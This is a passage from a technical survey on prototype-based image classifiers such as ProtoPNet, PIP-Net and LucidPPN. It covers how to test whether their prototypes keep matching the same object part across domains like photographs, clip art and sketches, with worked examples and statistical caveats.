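The experiment shows that a ProtoPNet will use image quality when image quality predicts the label. It doesn't show that prototypes depend on compression marks when all classes have the same quality. Hoffmann and colleagues also didn't count how often the match moved to another part when they removed the marks. In a separate experiment, they found that noise designed to mislead the model, but too faint for people to see, could move a match from a bird's head to its stomach.

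### When shape and texture disagree

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant. In 450 of these images, both the shape and the texture came from the ten classes in the training data. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture's class for 55.1% of the 450 and the shape's class for 19.1%. With a prototype layer, the figures were 62.8% and 16.2%. Adding the layer therefore did not by itself make the network use shape more. The slightly worse result may be partly due to training, because the backbone stayed frozen in the prototype version.

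The researchers then added a penalty modelled on DANN. Its second classifier predicts whether a training image is clean, blurred, speckled or recoloured, rather than which domain it comes from. Together with prototypes, the penalty cut the share of texture-based answers to 29.7% and raised the share of shape-based answers to 29.8%. That is a large improvement, but 29.8% is still far below the model's 98.2% accuracy on clean photographs. These figures describe only class decisions. The model averages each prototype's similarity over the best-matching half of the image, so there is no single match to check for an object part.

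### LucidPPN: separate scores for colour and shape

Another approach is to separate the properties inside the model. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) does this with two branches. One receives a greyscale version of the image, so it can use shape and texture but not colour. The other receives a version shrunk to the size of the feature grid and processes each position separately, so it can use little besides colour.

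For each class m and part k, both branches produce a map with values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the two maps position by position, takes the highest product for each part, and averages over the K parts:

$$\hat y^{m} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{(i,j)}\ \left(z^{km}_{S,ij}\cdot z^{km}_{C,ij}\right)$$

Here z_S is the map for shape and texture, and z_C is the map for colour. LucidPPN gets its part masks from PDiscoNet, a network that needs only class labels. During training, a loss term pulls the greyscale maps towards these masks, so that a prototype with a given number represents the same part, such as the head, in every species.

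Pach and colleagues tested the model on bird photographs whose hues they had changed at random while keeping the brightness the same:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |

The greyscale branch's result follows from its design, because its input hardly changes when only the hue does. Colour added 1.6 points on ordinary photographs, but on those with altered hue it left the full model 8.6 points below its greyscale branch. For car models, where colour does little to identify the class, Pach and colleagues found that both versions reached 91.7%.

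The separate scores also help people judge how much colour mattered to a prediction. In a study with 40 participants, those who saw LucidPPN's grey patches, colour bars and colour patches without the scores did no better than chance at this, even though the pictures were designed to separate colour from shape. Participants who also saw the two scores did 23% better.

When the domain changes, LucidPPN can show that colour caused a mismatch, but it can't ensure that a prototype still matches its part. In an invented example, a prototype for a yellow wing is compared with a pencil sketch on old paper. The drawn wing scores 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for colour, a product of 0.09. A patch of yellowed paper scores 0.3 and 0.5, a product of 0.15, so the prototype matches the paper, although the greyscale map alone would have picked the wing.

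Using only the greyscale branch's map is a reasonable fallback when colours are unreliable, but Pach and colleagues acknowledge that it still mixes shape, texture and contrast. A sketch replaces feathers with a few lines, so a prototype that depended on the feathers would fail in the greyscale branch too. The part masks don't solve this, because they guide the model only on its training images.

### PIP-Net: training patches to match across altered views

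Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, leave the properties mixed and train the network to give the same answer when some of them change. PIP-Net has no stored prototype vectors. As in OPAL, each output channel serves as a prototype, and the channel values at each position add up to 1. The training procedure makes two altered views of each image, chosen so that a person would still consider them similar, and compares the channel values z′ and z″ at corresponding positions:

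$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

With two prototypes, if one view of a patch has the values (0.9, 0.1) and the other has (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second view instead has (0.1, 0.9), the product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The loss is zero only when both views assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. The network could reach zero loss by using one prototype for every patch, so a further term penalizes prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images.

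This training had the intended effect in experiments by Schlinge and colleagues, who slightly changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added mild noise, blur and compression, all at once. Of the three kinds of model they tested, PIP-Net had the most stable matches in both position and score. ProtoPNet was more sensitive to these changes on a set of ten easily distinguished animals than on bird species or car models. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet tends to use simpler features when the task is easier. If so, this is a concern for common transfer benchmarks, where the classes are often as different as a car and a train.

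But the alignment loss covers only the kinds of change that occur in training. The 31-point fall when hue is altered shows how much PIP-Net can still depend on colour. Its designers say that some prototypes represent a colour, such as "anything bright blue", rather than a part. The loss allows this as long as both views keep the colour.

Nauta and colleagues also report that, on average, 93% of a PIP-Net prototype's ten best test patches contain the same bird part when the backbone is a ConvNeXt, against 46% for ProtoPNet with a ResNet. PIP-Net reaches 65% with a ResNet, so the choice of backbone explains much of the difference. The ten best patches are also a favourable sample. PIP-Net's consistency score, which is calculated over all test photographs of a class, is much lower, and matches in a new domain are unlikely to resemble the ten best.

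The alignment loss needs no labels, so one could also apply it to unlabelled drawings. This would train the network to treat two views of a drawn wheel alike, but not to connect the drawn wheel with a photographed one, because both views always come from the same image.

PIP-Net can also leave an image unclassified when it finds none of its prototypes there. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of cat and dog photographs, a model trained on such photographs accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Rejecting an image is better than confidently matching a prototype to the wrong part. But a model that rejected a drawing of a cat would have failed to transfer, because the drawing still shows a cat.

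### A test that records both score and position

Someone who has a trained model and images with annotated parts could measure how much its prototypes depend on a surface feature:

1. Keep only prototypes that pick out one part consistently in the source images, and freeze the model.
2. Alter one surface feature, such as hue or compression, without moving any pixels, so that the part annotations stay valid.
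3. For each prototype and image, record the highest score and its position before and after the change, as well as the new score at the old position.
4. Check whether the new peak falls on the same annotated part as the old one.
5. Repeat with stronger changes and with other features, one at a time.

Schlinge and colleagues provide two measures for the third step: the change in the highest score divided by the original score, and the number of grid steps between the old and new peaks. The annotations are still necessary because a one-step move can leave the peak on a large wing or take it from the beak to the breast.

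| | Peak stays on its part | Peak moves to another part or the background |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high | The prototype hardly depends on this feature | Something else now matches equally well |
| Score falls | The part is still the best match, but it counts for less | The part no longer stands out |

The top right case is the easiest to miss. Suppose the prototype for red feet scores 4.0 on a bird's feet, and a change of hue turns the feet green and a blue flower red. The feet now score 0.8 and the flower 3.9. The highest score has fallen by only 2.5%, so a test that recorded only that score would not detect a problem. The method of Nauta, Jutte and colleagues would detect the drop at the feet but miss the flower. The stability score would show that the match had moved, but not that the flower scored almost as high as the feet had.

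ProtoPNet's score changes fastest near an exact match, so equal drops in the score can correspond to very different changes in distance. With the constant used earlier, the squared distance grows by about 0.016 when the score drops from 6 to 4, but by about 1.9 when it drops from 2.4 to 0.4. Recording the distances as well as the scores makes this difference visible.

A prototype that passes this test for hue, texture and compression separately may still fail on a drawing, which changes all three at once and usually simplifies the shape too.

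## How can one test whether a prototype picks out the same part in both domains?

Changing the hue of a photograph leaves every part where it was, so one can compare the location of a prototype's best match before and after the change. A photograph of one motorcycle and a clip-art drawing of another have their parts in different places, so one can only compare how often the prototype's best match falls on each part across many photographs and many drawings.

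Huang and colleagues do this counting for a single domain in their consistency score, and the protocol below extends it to two. No published study appears to have run such a two-domain test on prototypes. In August 2026, Carretero and colleagues still reported consistency only for bird photographs, and they warn against generalizing from that one benchmark.

### Counting parts in two domains

The test needs a frozen model, images of the same classes from both domains, and the same list of parts marked in both.

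1. Take source images of the prototype's class that the model did not train on. Centre the box on the peak of each activation map and compute the share of hits for each part, counting only images in which that part is visible.
2. Call the part with the largest share m, the prototype's main source part. Continue only if its share is at least 0.8.
3. Compute the shares again on target images of the same class, with the same way of drawing the box.
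4. Sort the prototype into one of four outcomes, checking the rules in the order given here.

| Outcome in the target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Silent | Fewer than half of the images reach the prototype's normal score |
| Kept | The share for m is at least 0.8 |
| Switched | The share for m is below 0.8, but another part reaches 0.8 |
| Scattered | No part reaches 0.8 |

A reasonable "normal score" is the level that 95% of the prototype's scores on source images exceed. ProtoPNet always reports a best match, so without a rule like this a meaningless peak would count as evidence. But line drawings may lower every score while leaving the peaks on the right parts, so it helps to report the results without the silent rule as well.

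Part retention is the share of source-consistent prototypes that keep their part. If f^S and f^T are the shares in the source and the target, then

$$R = \frac{\#\{p:\ f^{S}_{m}\ge 0.8\ \text{and}\ p\ \text{is kept}\}}{\#\{p:\ f^{S}_{m}\ge 0.8\}}$$

Researchers have to settle the list of parts before they look at the target results. Suppose a bird prototype hits the beak in 28 of 30 photographs and the forehead in 27, and in 30 drawings it hits the beak in 23 and the forehead in 27. Under the rules, this counts as a switch, although the box has barely moved. Merging parts that usually share a box avoids the problem. Carmichael and colleagues also merge the left and right versions of each bird part, partly because their training flips images at random, which makes a left wing look like a right one. For vehicles, researchers have to decide whether a move from the front wheel to the rear wheel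 counts as a change.

Other measures are less suitable. *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses purity, a measure from PIP-Net that covers only a prototype's ten best patches. Those ten patches may all show wheels even if the prototype falls on the road in 60 of 100 drawings. *ProtoQuant* also measures how far a prototype's box moves when the background changes. This test needs no part labels, but it works only when both versions of the image show the same object in the same place.

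### A worked example

In this invented example, a motorcycle class has ten prototypes, and there are 30 renderings and 30 photographs with every part visible. Six prototypes are consistent in the renderings. The counts below are out of 30, and a box can hit more than one part.

| Prototype | Main source part | Hits in source | Hits in target | Most frequent other part in target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
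| A | Front wheel | 28 | 26 | Headlamp, 4 | Kept |
| B | Headlamp | 27 | 25 | Handlebar, 9 | Kept |
| C | Seat | 26 | 24 | Fuel tank, 11 | Kept |
| D | Mirror | 27 | 3 | Headlamp, 25 | Switched |
| E | Exhaust | 25 | 11 | Rear wheel, 10 | Scattered |
| F | Fuel tank | 26 | 6 | Seat, 13 | Scattered |

Part retention is 3 in 6, or 50%. Three of the ten prototypes keep a single part throughout. Both figures are necessary, because a model with only one consistent prototype could have a retention of 100%.

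Comparing the ordinary consistency scores from the two domains can completely miss a change in the part a prototype picks out. Prototype D counts as consistent in the photographs because it reliably picks out the headlamp there. If two of the four prototypes that failed in the renderings each happened to pick out a single part reliably in the photographs, the score would be 6 in 10 in both domains, although only three prototypes had kept their part.

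### How many prototypes would fail without any change of domain?

A share computed from 30 images is imprecise. If a prototype's true share is 0.8, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}}\approx 0.07$$

Such a prototype passes the 0.8 cut-off on only about 61% of random samples of 30 images. A model made up of such prototypes would therefore show about 61% retention even if the "target" were another set of source images. With a true share of 0.85, retention would be about 85%, and with 0.9, about 97%.

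Many real prototypes may be close to the cut-off. When Carmichael and colleagues averaged the shares instead of applying the cut-off, most of their results were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Retention on held-out source images gives a realistic ceiling for retention in the target domain. To measure it, one selects the consistent prototypes on half of the source images and measures their retention on the other half. If retention is 85% on the held-out source images and 50% in the target, the change of domain accounts for about 35 points. Halving a set of 30 images leaves 15 and raises the standard error to about 0.10, so it helps to average over many splits. The target sample should be the same size as the held-out half, since a smaller sample would produce more failures even without a change of domain.

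The average change in the main part's share, f^T − f^S, is a useful addition because it has no cut-off. For a single prototype with 30 images in each domain, the change has a standard error of about 0.10, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 could easily be due to chance. An average fall of that size over hundreds of prototypes would be clear evidence of a real drop.

Retention also has sampling error. A retention rate of 50% measured on six consistent prototypes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 600 prototypes, the standard error would be about 2 points if they were independent, but the ten prototypes of each class share the same images. Resampling whole classes gives a more accurate estimate of the error because it accounts for this dependence.

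### Position, size and missing parts

The 72-pixel box covers about a tenth of the image, so a box centred on a random point hits a given part about 10% of the time, or less often if the part lies near the edge. This is the chance level against which to compare the shares. When a part is visible in only two target images, a random box hits it both times in about 1% of trials, which produces many chance matches across thousands of prototypes and a dozen parts. Requiring at least 20 images per part in each domain prevents most of these matches.

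A random box is too weak a control for prototypes that favour one position. A prototype that always peaks at the centre may hit the fuel tank in most renderings and most photographs, and so appear to pick out the same part in both. To detect this, one can take the prototype's peak positions from other images of the same class and count how often they would hit the part. If the share of hits stays near 0.8, position alone explains the result.

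The size of the object also affects retention. The box spans 36% of the width of a motorcycle 200 pixels wide, but 72% of one 100 pixels wide. If the target images show smaller objects, the box includes more parts, and retention rises even if the prototype is no better at picking out the same part. Cropping every image to the object, or scaling the box with the object, makes the domains comparable.

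A part may also be missing from an image, because cropping cut off a tail or an artist drew a bird without legs. Such images are already left out of the shares, but they are useful as a separate check. If a leg prototype scores as highly on legless birds as on birds with legs, it is evidently responding to something other than legs.

Finally, a study should report results separately for correctly and wrongly classified images. If prototypes match different parts only in wrongly classified images, the mismatches may help explain the errors. If they also do so in correctly classified images, the explanations are wrong even where the labels are right. At 30% accuracy, however, only 9 of 30 images are correct, and the standard error of a share of 0.8 rises to about 0.13. Shares averaged over many prototypes are then more reliable than the four outcomes. Even a prototype that still matches the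 same part may have no influence on the label, and the only way to test this is to remove it from the model.

### Part labels made by people

Human annotations are the natural reference, and on photographs they are precise. In *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked part locations on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with three annotators for each image of a man-made object. The median spread between annotators was 0.85% of the image's longer side. That is about 2 pixels on a 224-pixel image, which hardly matters for a 72-pixel box.

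Giving a part the wrong name is a greater danger than marking its position imprecisely. In a manual check, Dünkel and colleagues made larger corrections to 6.8% of the annotations, for instance where an annotator had confused left and right. Annotators may disagree more on drawings, because a few strokes can leave it unclear where a wing ends and the back begins.

The harder problem is to find images with the same parts marked in two domains, but some exist:

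- Shrivastava and Owens (2025), in *Self-Supervised Spatial Correspondence Across Modalities*, use PSC6K, a set of 6,250 pairs of photographs and human-drawn sketches with eight matching points in each pair. They also generated images from 50 text prompts in ten styles, such as photorealistic, anime, watercolour and pixel art, and marked corresponding points by hand.
- *SketchRef* (2024) has annotations that photographs share with sketches of them. They comprise 17 points for people, 106 for faces and 20 for dogs, cats, cows, horses and sheep.
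- *Instance Segmentation of Scene Sketches Using Natural Image Priors* (2025) lists several sketch datasets with labelled parts, such as the body, wings and head of a bird. To combine these with the bird photographs, one would have to merge the photographs' 15 points into the same few regions.

Matched pairs of photographs and sketches allow a simpler test that needs no part names. If a prototype's box contains point 3 in the photograph, it should also contain point 3 in the sketch. This is similar to the stability score, with a sketch in place of added noise. But a sketch of a particular photograph tends to keep its pose and layout, so matched pairs are probably an easier test than unrelated photographs and drawings.

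The number of classes also limits how precisely retention can be measured. A model trained on the five animals in *SketchRef*, with ten prototypes each, has 50 prototypes. If 20 of them are consistent, a retention of 50% has a standard error of at least 11 percentage points.

### Labels from diffusion features

If the target domain has no labels, a matching model can transfer them from the source. A person marks the centre of a wheel in one rendering, and the model searches for the same point in every photograph. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) match points with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Their method, DIFT, adds a chosen amount of noise to an image, runs the image through the network once and uses the activations of a middle layer as features. It averages these features over several random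 samples of noise. It then matches a marked point in one image to the location in the other whose feature vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point.

The amount of noise affects the kind of match. With little noise, the features mostly describe fine detail, while more noise makes them describe what the object is, until the noise is strong enough to distort the object's structure. Tang and colleagues chose the noise level and layer by testing combinations on labelled photographs.

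The usual measure of accuracy is the percentage of predicted points within a set distance of the correct point, such as 10% of the object's longer side. At that tolerance, DIFT with Stable Diffusion reached 52.9% on SPair-71k, a set of photograph pairs covering 18 kinds of object. Accuracy varied widely by object, from 79.5% for birds to 31.2% for boats. On the bird photographs used for consistency scores, DIFT reached 83.5% with a tolerance of 10% of the image size. Tang and colleagues also show matches between photographs and oil paintings, but only in selected examples.

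Shrivastava and Owens measured accuracy when the two images differ in style. The table gives the percentage of correct points at two tolerances.

| Method | Ten styles: 10% | Ten styles: 5% | Photo and sketch: 10% | Photo and sketch: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (nearest feature vector) | 56.5 | 23.1 | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| DIFT | 58.0 | 39.8 | not tested | not tested |
| SD-DINO (combines diffusion and DINOv2 features) | 80.7 | 60.1 | 70.5 | 33.1 |
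| GeoAwareSC (trained on labelled matches) | 79.7 | 68.3 | not tested | not tested |
| PSCNet (trained on photo–sketch pairs) | not tested | not tested | 84.7 | 57.9 |
| Shrivastava and Owens | 84.2 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 53.6 |

Shrivastava and Owens start from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels, and train on unlabelled images from both domains. Their model goes from a point in one image to its match in the other and back again, and they train it to return to the point where it started.

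These error rates are high enough to make the test unreliable. Suppose a prototype hits the wheel in 90% of the target images, and the matcher marks the wheel correctly in 58% of them, with errors unrelated to the prototype's. The measured share would be roughly 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52, and the prototype would count as scattered. Even a matcher that is right 84% of the time would give about 0.76, which is below the cut-off. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because a 72-pixel box allows for some errors that count as wrong in the table, but low retention measured with DIFT labels might still reflect only DIFT's errors.

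Errors that the matcher shares with the tested model instead raise the measured share. Suppose a wheel prototype falls on the wheel in half of the drawings and on a round headlamp in the other half, so its true share is 0.5. The matcher also mistakes the headlamp for the wheel in 20% of the drawings. If the prototype falls on the headlamp in all of those drawings, the two agree in 70% of the drawings, and the measured share is 0.7. This risk is greatest when both models use the same backbone or learned from the same images, and using a matcher from a different family reduces it. A person should also check a random sample of labels, including those that agree with the prototype, because shared errors never show up as disagreements.

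Some errors are predictable because models confuse repeated parts, such as wheels. Dünkel and colleagues found that DINOv2 scored 78.9% when any part of the right kind counted as correct, but 60.4% when it had to find the exact part, such as the front left wheel. For furniture, which has identical legs, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 45.5%. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator that Tang and colleagues use, scored lower on both measures, at 60.5% and 49.0%. But when models only had to choose between parts of the same kind, it was the best, with 76.8% against 71.9% for DINOv2 and about 41% for guessing. Merging repeated parts in the list avoids most of these errors.

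Matchers trained on labelled points may not generalize to other points, so a good score on familiar points does not guarantee good labels for the parts a prototype model uses. *Jamais Vu* (2025) provides a benchmark to test this generalization, using points outside the usual training set, such as the corners of a bottle's label.

A matcher also always returns a location, even when the part is missing from the image, so information about which parts are visible must come from another source. Despite these problems, *TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) uses DIFT to transfer part maps from one generated image per class to several domains, then treats the transferred maps as ground truth.

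### Vision-language models and human raters as graders

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could name the part inside each box. To test how well such models find parts in photographs, Dünkel and colleagues marked four candidate points in an image and asked which one matched a given part. They asked each question four times with the options in a different order, and counted it as correct only if the model answered correctly every time.

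The best model scored 54.0% when the question described the part in words, such as "center point of the front left wheel of a bus", but only 34.2% when the question marked the part in a second photograph. Picking one point at random and sticking to it would score 25%, and DINOv2 scored 81.0% on the same choices. The tested models included Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Anyone who uses one should first measure its errors on hand-labelled images from the target domain. Given these results, asking the model to name the part in the box may work better than showing it two patches and asking whether they match.

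*ProtoTTA* (Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, to grade explanations for 100 noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted bird photographs. It rated from 1 to 5 whether the highlighted region was a meaningful part of the bird and whether it looked like the prototype. The unadapted model averaged 4.14 on the first question and 3.66 on the second. But a prototype that had moved from the head to the wing could still receive a 5 on the first question, because the wing is also a meaningful part. The second rating is closer to what is needed, but it measures resemblance rather than whether the part is the same.

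Human raters can name parts that a fixed list of points leaves out, such as a wing bar. Huang and colleagues' objection that ratings are subjective applies more to judging whether two patches look alike than to naming the part in a box, because others can usually check the name. Raters still need a definition of what counts as one part. In an example with artificial bird images, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits one inconsistent prototype into two that it calls consistent, one showing a leg and the other a red wing together with a leg. A rater who had to choose a single part might call the second one inconsistent.

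The amount of work is a more serious obstacle. With 600 consistent prototypes, 30 target images per prototype and three raters per box, one model requires 54,000 judgements, and every new model requires a new set. Marked points can be made once and reused for every model. It is therefore sensible to use marked points for the main test and human raters for a sample of the switched and scattered prototypes, where a fixed list of parts is most likely to mislead.

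### Corrupted bird photographs as a first test

The study by Abootorabi and colleagues is the closest existing work, and its data would allow a proper test of whether prototypes pick out the same part, with little extra work. They took a prototype model with 85.4% accuracy on clean bird photographs and tested it on the photographs after applying 13 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. Accuracy fell to 51.9% on average. They then compared the model's behaviour on clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs, with and without an update that adapts the model to the corrupted images.

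Their measures concern scores and classes rather than parts. One is the cosine similarity between the prototype scores for the clean photograph and those for the corrupted one. This similarity was 88.2 out of 100 for the unadapted model, despite the large drop in accuracy. Another is how much of the evidence for the correct species comes from that species' own prototypes. A third is how often the predicted label stays the same. None of the three would change if a head prototype moved to the wing and kept its score.

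These photographs already have part annotations. Twelve of the 13 corruptions leave every part in place, so the annotated points would need adjusting only for the elastic distortion, which shifts pixels. Each prototype in this model consists of four smaller pieces that match separate patches, so the test would need a box for each piece. Running the unadapted model on clean and corrupted photographs would measure the effect of the corruption alone, and running the adapted model on the same corrupted photographs would show what the update changed. Fog and noise leave a bird's outline and pose intact, so a sensible next step for any model that does well would be to test it on the photo–sketch pairs.

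## What do prototypes match after a classifier has been adapted to a new domain?

Xiao and colleagues fitted prototypes to the frozen features of classifiers that DANN had already adapted. Their work provides the most direct evidence of what prototypes match across a domain gap as wide as the one between product pictures and clip art.

Before Xiao and colleagues made what they call the first attempt to show what knowledge an adapted model has transferred, Hou and Zheng (2021) had already tried a different method in *Visualizing Adapted Knowledge in Domain Transfer*. They gave an image to either the source model or the adapted model, and a translated copy to the other. They changed the copy until both models gave similar outputs, so the remaining difference between the two images represents the difference in what the models learned. This method produces a changed version of a whole image and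 doesn't link parts in one domain to parts in the other.

### How to fit prototypes to a frozen classifier

Xiao and colleagues use a ResNet-34 backbone, with the same 7 by 7 grid and ten prototypes per class as in ProtoPNet. The training objective for the prototypes has four terms:

$$L = L_{Cls} + \alpha L_c + \beta L_s + \gamma L_{Fid}$$

L_c and L_s are ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses, calculated only on the source product pictures and not on clip art. Minimizing them pulls a sink prototype toward some patch of each sink picture and away from the patches of other products.

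L_Cls is the usual classification loss, computed on images from both domains with DANN's predictions as the labels. The aim is to explain DANN's decisions, including its mistakes, so a clip-art sink that DANN classifies as a bucket is labeled a bucket.

L_Fid, the fidelity loss, compares all the class probabilities and not only the top label. It applies to target images:

$$L_{Fid} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left\| q(x_i)-b(x_i)\right\|_1$$

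Here n_t is the number of target images, b(x) is DANN's list of class probabilities for image x, and q(x) is the prototype classifier's list. Suppose x is a clip-art image of a sink, and DANN gives probabilities of 0.70 for bucket, 0.20 for sink and 0.10 for everything else, while the prototype classifier gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If "everything else" is a single class, the loss for this image is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30.

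In this example, the prototype classifier can reduce both L_Cls and L_Fid by scoring the sink prototypes lower on a picture of a sink. If DANN misclassifies nearly all clip-art sinks, training favours sink prototypes that score low on them. That is appropriate for explaining DANN, but prototypes fitted to the same features without L_Cls and L_Fid might match more of the clip-art sinks.

Training runs for 100 passes through the data. After every tenth pass, Xiao and colleagues project each prototype onto the nearest source patch of its class and then refit the last layer. A prototype for sinks is therefore a piece of a product picture. For targets that also have labels, *Explainable Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) instead uses separate source and target prototypes and projects each set onto patches from its own domain. Users then see a target example beside a target image, but they still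 have to check whether the source prototype and its target counterpart stand for the same part.

### How closely do the prototypes follow DANN?

On Office-Home, the prototype classifier averaged 62.99% accuracy over the 12 pairs of domains, against 63.20% for DANN itself. The largest gap was 0.71 points, from product pictures to clip art. On DomainNet-126, which has 126 classes in four domains (real images, clip art, paintings and sketches), the prototype classifier averaged 54.00% and DANN 58.24%, and the gap reached 6.23 points from sketches to paintings. Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger adaptation method on Office-Home and lost only 0.23 points on average.

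They read the small accuracy gaps on Office-Home as a sign that the prototypes capture most of the information DANN uses. But similar accuracy is weak evidence for this, because two classifiers that are each right on about 63% of the images could both be right on as few as 26% and give different answers on all the others. The two classifiers here surely agree much more often than that, since one was trained to imitate the other. The share of images they label the same way would measure their agreement directly.

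Even if the prototype classifier agreed with DANN on every image, this would not show that DANN relies on the parts in the pictures, because many different sets of prototypes could produce the same answers. The evidence is weaker on DomainNet-126, where the prototype classifier often fails to match DANN's accuracy.

### Flowers and sinks

To see what the prototypes match, Xiao and colleagues chose two classes from the transfer from product pictures to clip art. Overall accuracy on the clip art was 54.02%, but the two classes are near opposite ends of the range:

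| Class | Accuracy on product pictures | Accuracy on clip art | What the prototypes match in clip art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.90% | 88.89% | Green stems and petals, as in the product pictures |
| Sink | 100.00% | 2.38% | Partly similar pieces of sinks, partly background; one prototype almost only background or other irrelevant areas |

The paper shows three of the prototypes most closely related to each class, with example matches from both domains. The flower prototypes match stems and petals of various shapes in both. The paper says that two of the sink prototypes "presumably" represent the edge and the hose of a sink. In clip art, these two match some similar pieces but also match the background, and the third hardly matches the sink at all.

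The contrast fits the accuracy figures. Hugging Face's *Office Home* page lists a minimum of 39 clip-art images per class, so an accuracy of 2.38% probably means that the model recognized one sink out of 42, or two out of 84. The model therefore misclassified almost any clip-art sink that Xiao and colleagues could have picked. The sinks show that bad matches can accompany wrong labels. Testing for the more worrying case, in which the label is right but the matches are wrong, would require classes with middling accuracy, where one can compare correctly and incorrectly classified images.

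It is also unclear how strongly the sink prototypes responded to the background, because Xiao and colleagues discuss where the matches fell but not how high they scored. Low scores would mean that the prototypes had no real match, while high scores would point to a different fault, that the network represented the background as similar to a sink.

The source images may be part of the explanation. Activeloop's *office home dataset* page describes the product domain as pictures of objects without a background, so training on them does little to teach a prototype to distinguish a sink from a tiled wall. Colour may also matter, since stems are usually green in both clip art and photographs, whereas a drawing often loses the shine of a steel basin. The flower prototypes may therefore still match the same part because its colour changed little between domains. A black-and-white drawing of a flower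 would be a good test of this.

A few example pictures are also weak evidence of how often a match is right. If a prototype missed its part in 30% of the clip-art images, three matches picked at random would still all look right about a third of the time, and these were not picked at random. Without counts, people can also interpret a change in the highlighted region as they like. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (2025) also uses pictures to compare highlighted regions across domains, and takes the differences as evidence that its model adapts its concepts to each domain. The same differences could be taken as evidence that the concepts had changed.

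The two classes could be checked properly without much work. For the sinks, ten prototypes and 42 images would mean 420 judgements of whether a box contains the basin, the tap, the edge or none of these. Fitting the same kind of prototypes to a network without adaptation would then show whether DANN improved or worsened the matches, which the published comparison cannot show.

### Deleting prototypes one at a time

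Xiao and colleagues used the removal test described earlier to check whether the same prototypes matter in both domains. They deleted the prototypes most closely related to a class one at a time, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the drops in source and target accuracy. The correlation is 1 if the deletions, ranked by how much they reduce accuracy, fall in the same order in both domains.

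Xiao and colleagues ran the test on two pairs of domains. Across all classes, accuracy fell similarly in the source and target domains. The same was true for flowers, and for backpacks in the transfer from real-world photographs to product pictures. For sinks and computers (the latter with only 21.88% accuracy in the target domain), the two curves looked different and the correlations were low. They conclude that the prototypes transfer useful knowledge for flowers and backpacks, but too little for sinks and computers.

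For sinks, however, the correlation could hardly have been high. If the model recognizes only one clip-art sink at the start, deleting ten prototypes in turn can lower target accuracy only once, from 2.38% to zero. If each drop is measured from the previous step, and the ten drops in the source all differ, the Spearman correlation can be at most about 0.52, even if every prototype matches exactly the right part. If the drops are measured from the starting accuracy, they accumulate in both domains, and any two steadily falling curves will be highly correlated.

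High correlations are also hard to interpret because ProtoPNet's similarity score is above zero even for a poor match. Deleting a prototype with a positive weight therefore lowers the total for its class in every image, whatever the prototype matched there. Suppose a hose prototype scores 2.0 on the hose in a product picture and 2.0 on a striped curtain in clip art. Deleting it lowers the sink class's total by the same amount in both images. A correlated drop shows that the prototype contributes to the class total in both domains, but not that it matches the same part.

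The test would be more informative if it deleted one prototype at a time, restored it before deleting the next, and recorded the change in both the class total and accuracy. The total would still vary where accuracy is already close to zero. Combining the changes in the total with part labels would show which prototypes matter in both domains but for different reasons.

### When wings and tails change places

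DANN makes the features of the two domains hard to tell apart, but this alone does not guarantee that a wing prototype will keep matching wings. In an invented example, every bird, photographed or drawn, has one wing patch and one tail patch. Wings lie at point A in feature space and tails at point B in the photographs, while the drawings have these positions swapped. The two domains then have identical feature distributions, but a wing prototype learned at A from the photographs matches tails in the drawings.

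This could happen if the network had learned to tell wings from tails by fine stripes. In the photographs, the wings have stripes and the tails are plain, but the artist shaded the tails with fine lines and left the wings blank.

The wing prototype comes from a photograph, so it sits at A. If the squared distance between A and B is 4, ProtoPNet's formula gives these scores:

| Patch | Score of the wing prototype in photographs | Score of the wing prototype in drawings |
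|---|---|---|
| Wing | 9.21 | 0.22 |
| Tail | 0.22 | 9.21 |

In both domains, half of the patches are at A and half are at B. A domain classifier given one patch at a time does no better than chance, so its error is 0.5 and the estimated distance between the domains is 2(1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0. Although the domains are perfectly aligned, the wing prototype matches the tail in every drawing.

The other measures in the usual evaluation don't reveal the swap, because the wing and tail prototypes each have a highest score of 9.21 in every photograph and every drawing. The class totals are therefore identical, the label stays correct, and deleting either prototype has the same effect in both domains. Only a test that checks which part each prototype matches would detect the swap, and it would show a part retention of 0%.

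Plots that colour features by domain don't reveal such a swap either. *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) illustrates alignment on Office-Home with t-SNE plots, showing source images in red and target images in black. t-SNE draws high-dimensional features as points on a page and tries to keep neighbours together. A similar plot of the bird patches would show two clusters, each an even mixture of red and black, whether or not the wings and tails had changed places.

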